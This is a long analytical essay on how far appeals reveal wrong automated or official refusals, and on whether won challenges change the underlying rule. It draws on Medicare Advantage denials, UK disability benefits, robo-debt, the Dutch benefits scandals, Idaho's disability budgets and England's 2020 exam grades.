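The high success rates don't prove that nearly all of those refusals were wrong. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* takes them as a sign that "the initial decisions were often wrong", but LeadingAge speaks for care providers, who are paid when insurers approve a stay. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used a naviHealth algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care, and that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on how many refusals were reversed on appeal. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth has said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

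Suppose a company refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal, and 8 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, 8 of those 10 refusals were wrong and 2 were correct. Nobody has reviewed the other 90, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8 to 98.

In general, if people appeal a share a of refusals and win a share r of their appeals, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between

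ar and 1 − a(1 − r).

The width of the range is always 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. The reversal rate moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width.

| | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
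| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

For the figures in the nH Predict complaint, the range runs from about 0.2% to 99.98%.

The truth is probably not near either end of the range. Doctors tend to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they don't appeal are probably more often justified than the ones they do. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, or never learn that they can. Success rates may depend heavily on who appeals. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 64% of the time, whereas they appealed nearly 20% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26% of the time.

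A reversal also doesn't prove that the original refusal was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The insurer would then have been right to refuse based on the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along. An insurer might also reverse a refusal because the claim is too small to be worth disputing. Stewart's survey of court and regulatory cases has the same limitation to a greater degree, because it includes only disputes that reached a court or regulator.

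### Disability benefits in England and Wales

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of disability. Officials decide PIP claims, so the records show how appeals work when a person makes the first decision. A claimant who disagrees with the decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

In the five years to April 2026, 28% of mandatory reconsiderations of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions changed the award, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). About a third of people who completed a reconsideration after an initial decision went on to appeal. Tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions at a hearing. But claimants won 63% of PIP appeals between July and September 2025, according to tribunal figures in Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals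 fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*.

The 63% and the 3% are both official statistics, but they have different denominators, so a critic of the department can quote the first and a minister the second. The 3% is a share of everyone who was assessed, including people who got exactly what they asked for. The 63% is a share of only the people who persisted through two stages. Neither figure shows how many claimants thought the decision was wrong and gave up.

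The PIP records show that when the department reassessed an existing award and the claimant appealed, it changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 45% of cases. It had already reconsidered all of those decisions without fully satisfying the claimant. New medical evidence may explain some of the changes, but the figure fits the inspector general's suggestion that officials review more carefully when an outsider is about to check their work.

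### What random checks find

A random sample of refusals includes ones that nobody appealed. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts re-examined 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, so Medicare itself would probably have approved it.

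That 13% is far below the reversal rate. In the same year, insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the refusals that people appealed, but people appealed only 7.5% of refusals. Suppose both sets of figures described the same 1,000 refusals. About 130 would be wrong, and people would appeal 75. Even if all 75 were wrong and every appeal succeeded, 55 wrong refusals would stand. The comparison is rough because the 13% comes from a small sample from one week, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But it suggests that in 2019 appeals missed a large share of the mistakes, and that most refusals were correct under Medicare's rules.

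The 13% counts refusals that were mistakes by Medicare's rules, but many of them followed the insurer's own policy. Some insurers, for example, required an X-ray before paying for a more advanced scan, though Medicare's rules didn't. The official guidance was too vague to settle whether insurers could do this. An expert applying the insurers' criteria would have found fewer mistakes in the same files. In other cases the insurer asked for more documents when the file already contained enough, which is a mistake by either standard.

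States routinely make checks of this kind in SNAP, the American food benefits programme, by reviewing cases in which they refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. In the 2023 fiscal year, 17% of these decisions were inaccurate, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The headline error rate was 44.5% because it also counts late decisions and faulty procedures or notices. In 2024 it was 43.8%. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) shows state rates ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, but does not report how many of the errors were wrong decisions.

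Missing or unclear notices help explain why people don't appeal. In 2023, states sent no notice in 7% of cases, and 15% of notices were vague or hard to understand. A family that gets no notice may not find out about the decision until its payments stop.

### Feeling fairly treated and being able to win

Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports experiments on how people judge automated decisions. In one, first published as *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), researchers asked 267 people about an imaginary loan application, varying whether the applicant received an explanation and could appeal, and whether a person oversaw the system. Explanations made participants think the applicant had been better informed, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer.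 Both judgments contributed to how fair the whole process seemed. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

A follow-up study looked more closely at human involvement, this time in a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. In a survey of 223 people, who made the decision mattered because it changed how competent and principled participants thought the decision maker was. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human involvement helps but shouldn't be limited to having a person make the final decision.

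These findings are about people's impressions, which can be far from their real influence. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), students worked towards a target that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, and others only afterwards, when it could no longer change. Even the second group thought the procedure was fairer than students with no say did. A bank could therefore make its customers happier with an appeal that never succeeds, so one has to look at outcomes to know whether Marta can win.

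People's accounts of what they would need are more useful for designing an appeal. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a realistic letter from their city that accused them of letting their home illegally, threatened a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The letter mentioned that the city used AI. Participants then read a sheet that described the system and listed the facts that had raised their risk score.

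The participants wanted to talk the information through with an official or an outside adviser, not just receive it. They also wanted to know who was responsible for what, and to have support in making their case from the city and from other people in the same position. This supports providing case workers and allowing group challenges, as several of the earlier views recommend. But the accusation was fictional, the participants had homes to let, and a third of them knew a lot about AI. Someone who has just lost a benefit may need more help than they did and may be less able to ask for it.

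### Do reviewers defer to the score?

Most experiments on whether reviewers correct mistakes test people who see a machine's recommendation while making a decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

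Expertise helps reviewers catch mistakes, but even experienced reviewers often miss them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists got about 80% of the scans right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 45%.

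Staff in real agencies sometimes correct a tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child protection tool to show screeners some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could see when a score didn't fit.

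*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. People seem to correct a machine well when they have relevant knowledge it lacks, and badly when they have only its output and a vague duty to check it.

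Reviewers should find mistakes more easily in an appeal, because the applicant tells them where to look. Marta's letter from the hospital is the kind of information that the model lacks. The high reversal rates in health insurance show that reviewers who receive an objection often change the outcome. But we shouldn't assume that an employee who approves a hundred scores a day, with no objections to consider, is as vigilant.

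Reviewers seem to perform better when they don't get an AI's advice immediately. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. People who had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or request it followed wrong advice less often than people who simply got the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an organisation that asks its staff which software they prefer may choose the wrong one. Explanations alone are a weak remedy, since Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that they made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

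Marta's bank could apply this by having the reviewer read her file and letter and write down a provisional view before seeing the 72%. The bank could also occasionally add cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' work and measure how many they catch. Neither step helps if reviewers suffer for disagreeing with the machine.

### Appeals drafted by AI

Writing an appeal takes time and often some knowledge of medicine or law. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health now draft patients' appeal letters based on the insurer's refusal, and anyone can ask a general chatbot to do the same. These tools could change the numbers in this section more than any new legal right would.

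The best evidence so far comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about financial companies. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints. The share was slightly higher in areas with less formal education, which suggests that the tools also help people who don't already write well.

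Language models may also help people win. Shin, Kim and Shin, in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, analysed more than a million of the same bureau's complaints and found that those written with a language model were more likely to get relief from the company. Because people who use AI might have better cases, the researchers also ran experiments that held the complaint itself constant. The AI-edited versions were clearer and more persuasive. This helps people with strong cases who write badly, but it would help people with weak cases just as much.

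It is much less clear whether AI has led more people to appeal. People appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so the share did not rise while chatbots were spreading quickly. Later data could look different, but the new reports for 2025 leave out the number of appeals. The success rates that the services publish are also hard to interpret. If a company's customers win 80% of their appeals, they are doing about as well as Medicare Advantage patients in general did in 2024.

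The bodies that receive appeals may struggle if more people appeal. If people had appealed 30% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, insurers would have had 1.2 million appeals to consider instead of 470,000. In Britain, the number of people waiting for a PIP appeal almost quadrupled in the four years to late 2025. Benefits and Work attributes the recent growth in open benefit appeals mainly to tribunals completing fewer cases, not to AI, but the growth shows that tribunals have little room for a surge. Appeal letters can also contain invented law. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a homeless man's claim in which his barrister had cited five cases that don't exist. The court concluded that she had either made them up deliberately or used AI. An overloaded insurer or agency might respond by having its own AI read the appeals, and then no person would reconsider the decisions.

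More appeals would also make the reversal rate easier to misread. Suppose that, thanks to AI, 50 of the 100 refused people in the earlier example appeal instead of 10, and 20 win instead of 8. Twelve more people have had a wrong refusal corrected, and the range of possible wrong refusals has narrowed from between 8 and 98 to between 20 and 70. But the reversal rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, so the company may say that AI is producing frivolous appeals.

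### What data would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is how many unappealed refusals are wrong. An organisation can estimate it by having independent experts decide a random sample of these cases afresh, without seeing the score or the original outcome. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 80 win. The company then re-examines 300 of the 900 refusals that were not appealed.

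| Wrong refusals in the sample of 300 | Estimate for all 900 | Total wrong refusals | Share that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 89 | 90% |
| 30 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| 150 | 450 | 530 | 15% |

The reversal rate is 80% in every row. In the top row, people who trust individual rights are largely correct about mistakes in single cases. In the bottom row, even an excellent appeals desk could leave most of the harm in place.

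Estimating how many refusals are wrong wouldn't be expensive. If the share is about 13%, a sample of around 480 refusals would measure it to within three percentage points. Comparing companies, types of care or groups of patients would need a sample of that size for each. The inspector general has recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the service and the contractor. KFF reports that Medicare is running a pilot to collect figures by plan and by service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Regulators would also need data on which refusals began with an automated score, which current figures don't show.

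Random sampling can't show why people don't appeal. To find out, an organisation could randomly choose half of the people it turns down, offer them a case worker or a ready-drafted appeal, and then compare how many people in each half appeal and how many win. If the offer doubles appeals and the reversal rate barely changes, many people with good cases had been giving up. If nearly all the extra appeals fail, most of the people who hadn't been appealing had little to gain.

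Finally, whoever re-examines the refusals needs a standard to judge them by. Checkers who apply the bank's policy would mark Marta's refusal at 72% as correct if the score hadn't changed after her car loan was taken off the file. They could also be asked to record whether the policy itself led to a bad result. The insurers' demand for an X-ray came to light because the inspector general's experts judged the refusals by Medicare's rules, not the insurers' own.

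## Whether a won challenge changes the rule

If a reviewer removes the closed car loan from Marta's file, the bank can go on treating everyone else as before. That is fine if the error affected only her. But if the bank's software never removes closed loans, correcting her file leaves the same mistake in the files of everyone who didn't appeal, and only a change to the software would help them.

Successful challenges differ widely in how much they change the rule for other people. English students got a national grading algorithm withdrawn in four days. In Australia, people kept winning cases against the robo-debt scheme for about three years while the government continued to issue debts under it.

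### Robo-debt

Robo-debt calculated debts as if people earned their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns $26,000 in six months of full-time work, then stops working and spends the other six months on a student benefit. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on the benefit. Unless she could disprove this with old payslips or bank statements, she would be given a debt to repay. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) notes that the department's own data showed stable fortnightly incomes for fewer than one in ten of its clients. The department's lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024).

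Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) reports that only 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review, and that reviewers often just averaged the income again. People could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could cancel a debt. From 2016 to 2022, nearly four out of five of the tribunal's decisions on averaging questioned it as proof of a debt (431 decisions, compared with about 114 that accepted it).

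Terry Carney, the law professor cited above, made one of them in March 2017, as a part-time member of the tribunal. He held that averaging couldn't establish a debt in law. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and in its written submissions it didn't answer two of the questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, and in September he learned that the government wouldn't renew his appointment. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme didn't find enough evidence to infer that the non-renewal was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

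These wins didn't affect other cases, because each decision settled only the debt before the tribunal. The tribunal heard such cases in private and didn't publish the results, so later applicants couldn't cite them. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions are usually public, but it never did. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The law required the head of the department to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but nobody told the head about these rulings.

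It was also cheap for the government to lose individual cases and not appeal. The scheme raised 794,000 debts, and the government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, about $2,200 per debt. At that average, giving up 431 debts would have cost less than $1 million, whereas an appeal that settled the law would have put the whole $1.751 billion at risk. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, so individual losses could never have made the scheme unprofitable.

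AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) publicly pointed out that the government had never appealed. An article by Carney that year helped prompt the social services department to seek outside legal advice. In August 2018 the department received draft advice that averaging was impermissible, but officials never had the draft finalised or acted on it.

It took a court case to end the scheme, and the government nearly avoided a court decision too. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid went to the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, who supposedly owed $3,725.04. Within a week the benefits agency, Centrelink, cut this to $602.87. It then recalculated without averaging and found that she owed nothing, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. So the lawyers filed a second case, for Deanna Amato. Her debt of $3,215.38 fell to $1.48, and later records showed that Centrelink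 had underpaid her by about $480. But this time the court had fixed a date for the final hearing, and a law firm had announced a class action. Two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told its staff to stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone. On 27 November 2019 the government consented to an order declaring that its demand to Amato was invalid.

Compensation took much longer. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026. A 2021 settlement was reached without evidence that the royal commission later uncovered.

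### A win that parliament reversed

The robo-debt challengers won because averaging broke a statute, and parliaments can change statutes. A second Centrelink case shows how much depends on this.

When someone's pay period overlapped two benefit periods, Centrelink spread the wages across the days of both, even if the person had earned everything in one of them. This practice, called income apportionment, affected up to 3 million people and up to $4.4 billion in debts, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). Matthew Chaplin challenged a 2019 debt from a supermarket job he had as a student.

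In August 2024 the tribunal ruled that the method was unlawful. This time the decision was public, but two months later the department announced that it would review debts using its own interpretation of the law (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Learning from merits review*, 2024). The Federal Court then also found the method unlawful, for different reasons. In late 2025 parliament retrospectively validated the method.

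The High Court dismissed Chaplin's appeal on 17 June 2026, ending his case. The Department of Social Services (2026) says the judges unanimously accepted its reading of the disputed phrase about when a person has "first earned, derived or received" income. The debts stand, and people can apply for a one-off payment of up to $600 for each affected debt.

The government had a practical reason for this. Most payslips don't show which days someone worked, so Centrelink couldn't accurately recalculate millions of old payments without going back to employers. The government could have cancelled the debts, but it declined on the grounds that this would be unfair to other debtors. The ombudsman considered that argument very weak, since the overpayments were entirely the government's fault. Carney nevertheless treats the case as one where precise individual justice was no longer possible.

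### The Dutch cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is almost the reverse of robo-debt, because parents mostly lost in court and those losses carried over to other cases. The tax authority's benefits office made parents repay the whole year's allowance if they couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't prove it had paid its own €500 share might owe the full €10,000. The office also chose whose claims to check using a risk model that had nationality as one of its inputs.

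Parents challenged these demands for years. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required full repayment, and lower courts followed it. A binding precedent helps everyone if the court gets the question right, but here it meant that even a parent with a sympathetic judge would lose. In October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation and allowed officials to consider whether a demand was proportionate. It later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

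By then journalists, members of parliament and the national ombudsman had been pressing the matter for some time. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the benefits office had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. A parliamentary inquiry that December criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned a month later. The state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, whether or not that parent had appealed.

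The challenge to SyRI was quicker because it attacked a law directly. SyRI combined data from different government agencies on subjects such as benefits, tax and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. None of them had to show that the system had misjudged a particular person.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. The court concluded that nobody could properly check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The state didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

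The challengers won without seeing the rule, because the court treated the secrecy as part of what was wrong. But a ruling on those grounds doesn't decide whether the government may score people for fraud at all. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider data-sharing law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

A French challenge takes the same route with better evidence. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the scoring system that the family benefits agency uses to decide whom to check. One of them, La Quadrature du Net, had obtained and published the code of earlier versions, which showed that being poor, being unemployed, or receiving a disability allowance while working raised a person's score. The groups argued that this was discriminatory. A court that accepted the argument would have to address what the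 system counts against people, which the judges in The Hague couldn't see in their case.

### Idaho's disability budgets

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities can use Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to pay for help that lets them live at home. In 2011 the state used a new tool to set their budgets, and many budgets fell. According to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, their lawsuit alleged cuts of up to 40%, and the state refused to disclose its formula, calling it a "trade secret". The *Memorandum Decision and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho lists complaints that the notices explained too little and that the budget tool and the appeal hearings were inadequate.

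The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho recounts that an early injunction returned budgets to their levels before July 2011 and stopped further cuts until the state sent proper notices and made the documents behind its calculations available. The injunction restored about $30 million a year and let the participants' experts examine the formula. They found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records as unusable and built the formula on the rest.

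In March 2016 the court struck down the formula, holding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The due process claim overturned the rule itself, although such claims normally secure only a fair hearing. The court could do this because a hearing is of little use if the disputed number comes from an unreliable formula.

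Replacing the formula has been much harder. A settlement that the judge provisionally approved in October 2016 called for an outside consultant to help design a new tool, with input from participants. Courthouse News reported at the time that this might take two years. The state later had until June 2022 to finish most of the changes. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho has yet to introduce a fair system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

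One candidate for the new system was a commercial assessment whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a judge ruled Idaho couldn't keep the manual from people throughout the process, including their appeals. Without that ruling, the state might have replaced its secret formula with another that recipients couldn't examine.

The order that kept the old budgets in place may have been the most valuable part of the case for the roughly 4,000 people affected. If they had needed to wait for the new tool, they would have lived with the cuts for more than a decade.

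Other American cases show that the legal ground for a win affects what the agency has to change. Bellovin's *Contestability* describes a 2017 case in which the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the state hadn't given proper notice before adopting a new method of allocating home care. An agency that loses on this ground can give notice, take comments and adopt the same method again. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), Michigan had refused welfare to people because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies. The court held that this denied them due process, so the state couldn't simply announce the same practice more clearly.

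### England's exam grades

The 2020 grading algorithm was designed to keep results comparable with those of earlier years, a choice many people would defend in the abstract. Teachers had submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Because teachers' grades were generous overall, Ofqual's model worked out how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its recent results and its students' earlier attainment. It then assigned those grades in rank order. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade could therefore miss out on one because of earlier students' results. For very small classes, which are more common at private schools, the model relied on the teachers' grades.

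When students received their A-level results on 13 August, almost 40% of the teachers' grades in England had been lowered. Schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. They could not appeal on the ground that a school's history shouldn't limit a student's grade.

Students protested in the streets, lawyers prepared court challenges, and Scotland had already abandoned its own version. On 17 August the government gave way. All students, including those who hadn't complained, received their teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher.

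This is the only one of these cases in which people overturned a standard without a court finding that it broke the law. They persuaded ministers that fairness to individuals mattered more than comparability between years. As a result, the share of top A-level grades (A* and A) rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Later applicants had to compete with students who had higher grades, and universities had to find places for many more people than they expected.

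### What helped a win to spread

| Challenge | How long it took | Who could change the rule | What happened to earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-debt at the tribunal | No change after about three years | The department, which ignored the rulings | Debts stood unless someone appealed |
| Robo-debt in the Federal Court | Nine months from the first filing | The court, by settling the law | Refunds, then compensation until 2026 |
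| Income apportionment | Seven years from Chaplin's debt notice | Parliament, which validated the method | Debts stand, with up to $600 for each |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Years of lost cases before 2019 | The Council of State | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| SyRI | About two years | The court | The ruling ended the system but didn't reopen individual cases |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Four years to end the formula | The court, but the state must build a new one | The court restored earlier budgets |
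| Exam grades | Four days | Ministers | Every student kept the better grade |

Disclosure mattered in most of the successful challenges, but it wasn't enough on its own. The Idaho participants couldn't attack the formula until the court made the state reveal it. In Australia, campaigners had understood averaging since 2017, but the department made only small adjustments.

The person hearing the challenge also needs the power to change the rule, or a way to refer the question to someone who has it. Members of Australia's first-tier tribunal had neither, so even if they saw the same legal fault hundreds of times, they could only cancel the debts one at a time.

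Joining claims together protects against the tactic the government tried in Masterton's case. An agency can cancel one claimant's debt, but it can't easily cancel the debts of a whole class without giving up the rule. Centrelink had cancelled Amato's debt too, and her case had no class behind it yet. A second claimant, a hearing date and an upcoming class action seem to have made the difference. Marta's bank could try the same tactic by quietly approving her loan as soon as she hired a lawyer.

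Publicity worked fastest in England, where hundreds of thousands of families received the results on the same morning and university places depended on them. Robo-debt letters arrived one at a time over several years. The effect of publicity may also depend on who the victims are. Carney cites research by Jacob Priergaard that attributes the stronger response in the Netherlands than in Australia partly to the childcare scandal having affected families in all walks of life, whereas most robo-debt victims were unemployed. The public has less sympathy for people whom newspapers call "dole bludgers".

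A ruling can change the rule for future cases without changing earlier decisions. If Marta's bank repairs the software that kept her car loan open, the people the bank refused last year won't benefit unless it searches for them. A duty to reopen similar cases is therefore important, especially for people who never realised they had grounds to complain.

The English and Idaho cases suggest that changing a rule also requires having something to replace it with. English ministers could drop the algorithm because they already had a teacher's grade for every student. Idaho had no other formula it could defend. When Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check welfare model, it could only go back to caseworkers who were biased too.

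### Australia's repairs

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which addressed the conditions that had let the department ignore the cases it lost. A new tribunal opened in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send important cases to a senior panel, whose decisions other members generally have to consider. Parliament also revived an independent council that can investigate systemic problems.

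Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on robo-debt by March 2017 at the latest. A department could still avoid a ruling from the panel by offering the applicant a good settlement, but the president could then refer the problem to ministers and the council. None of the five reforms he describes requires an agency to reopen similar cases.

Carney is less optimistic, because the tribunal can notice a pattern only if enough people appeal. He compares relying on individual appeals to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun. The royal commission also wanted the government to consider a law on automated decisions that would let experts examine the algorithms, and to consider setting up a body to audit them. When Carney wrote, the government had not proposed such a law.

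Even a change in the law may not change the software. A change to Australian law was supposed to let officials consider a jobseeker's circumstances before stopping her payments for missing appointments or other obligations. In August 2025 the ombudsman found that the department had never programmed this change into its system, which went on applying penalties automatically. An appeal, a court ruling or an act of parliament can fail in the same way unless someone checks what the program does afterwards.

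### What a few famous cases can support

These cases are a weak basis for general rules. People remember them because they became scandals or landmark judgments, so the sample leaves out organisations that lost one appeal, saw the problem and quietly fixed it, as well as faulty rules that nobody has discovered. The conditions also tend to occur together. England had publicity, a published method, ministers with the power to act and a ready alternative, so it is impossible to tell from its speed which mattered most.

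All of the cases also involve governments. Ministers answer to voters, and courts can test public decisions against constitutions and human rights. A bank may change its lending rule after a complaint without telling anyone, and it may settle a lawsuit on condition that the claimant doesn't discuss it. *Mobley v. Workday* could provide better evidence about private companies if it reaches a judgment.

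Larger collections of cases don't yet show whether a won challenge changes the rule. *Beyond Explanation* includes 168 cases, but it counts a $50,000 settlement as a success whether or not the defendant changed its system. Official appeal statistics usually report only how many decisions were overturned.

A 2024 investigation by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined whether agencies learn from the appeals they lose. It covered four agencies that together accounted for about 96% of new tribunal cases. None had a public strategy for learning from tribunal outcomes, and only two had any agency-wide approach. They learned least from the cases they settled, even though an agency has most reason to settle when its rule is in doubt. The ombudsman recommended that agencies report their overturn, settlement and withdrawal rates to senior executives every quarter, then set goals for improvement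 and measure their progress.

Alongside those figures, the organisation should record whether the fault in each successful appeal lay in the person's file, in a fact the system had overlooked, or in the rule. If the rule was at fault, the organisation should also record whether and when the rule changed, how many earlier decisions it had affected, and how many of those were reopened. Suppose an agency loses 1,000 appeals, 900 because of mistakes in individual files and 100 because of a faulty rule, and 20 of those 100 lead to a rule change. The agency learned from 20% of the appeals that exposed a faulty rule, though a hostile critic could divide by all 1,000 and report 2%.

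Grouping the appeals by reason would also help. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor both the number and the nature of challenges, and to build in a way to stop using a system that people can't adequately contest. Robo-debt would have looked sound by number alone, with about one tribunal case for every 2,000 debts, but grouping the cases by reason would have shown hundreds of decisions with the same legal objection.

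Researchers could also use Australia's reforms to test some of the conditions. They could compare how long rules stayed in use after the tribunal found them unlawful, for findings made before and after October 2024. If publication and the new panel make a difference, agencies should now drop unlawful rules sooner. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because agencies may also be more careful for a few years after a scandal. Repeating it in a decade would show whether the effect had lasted.
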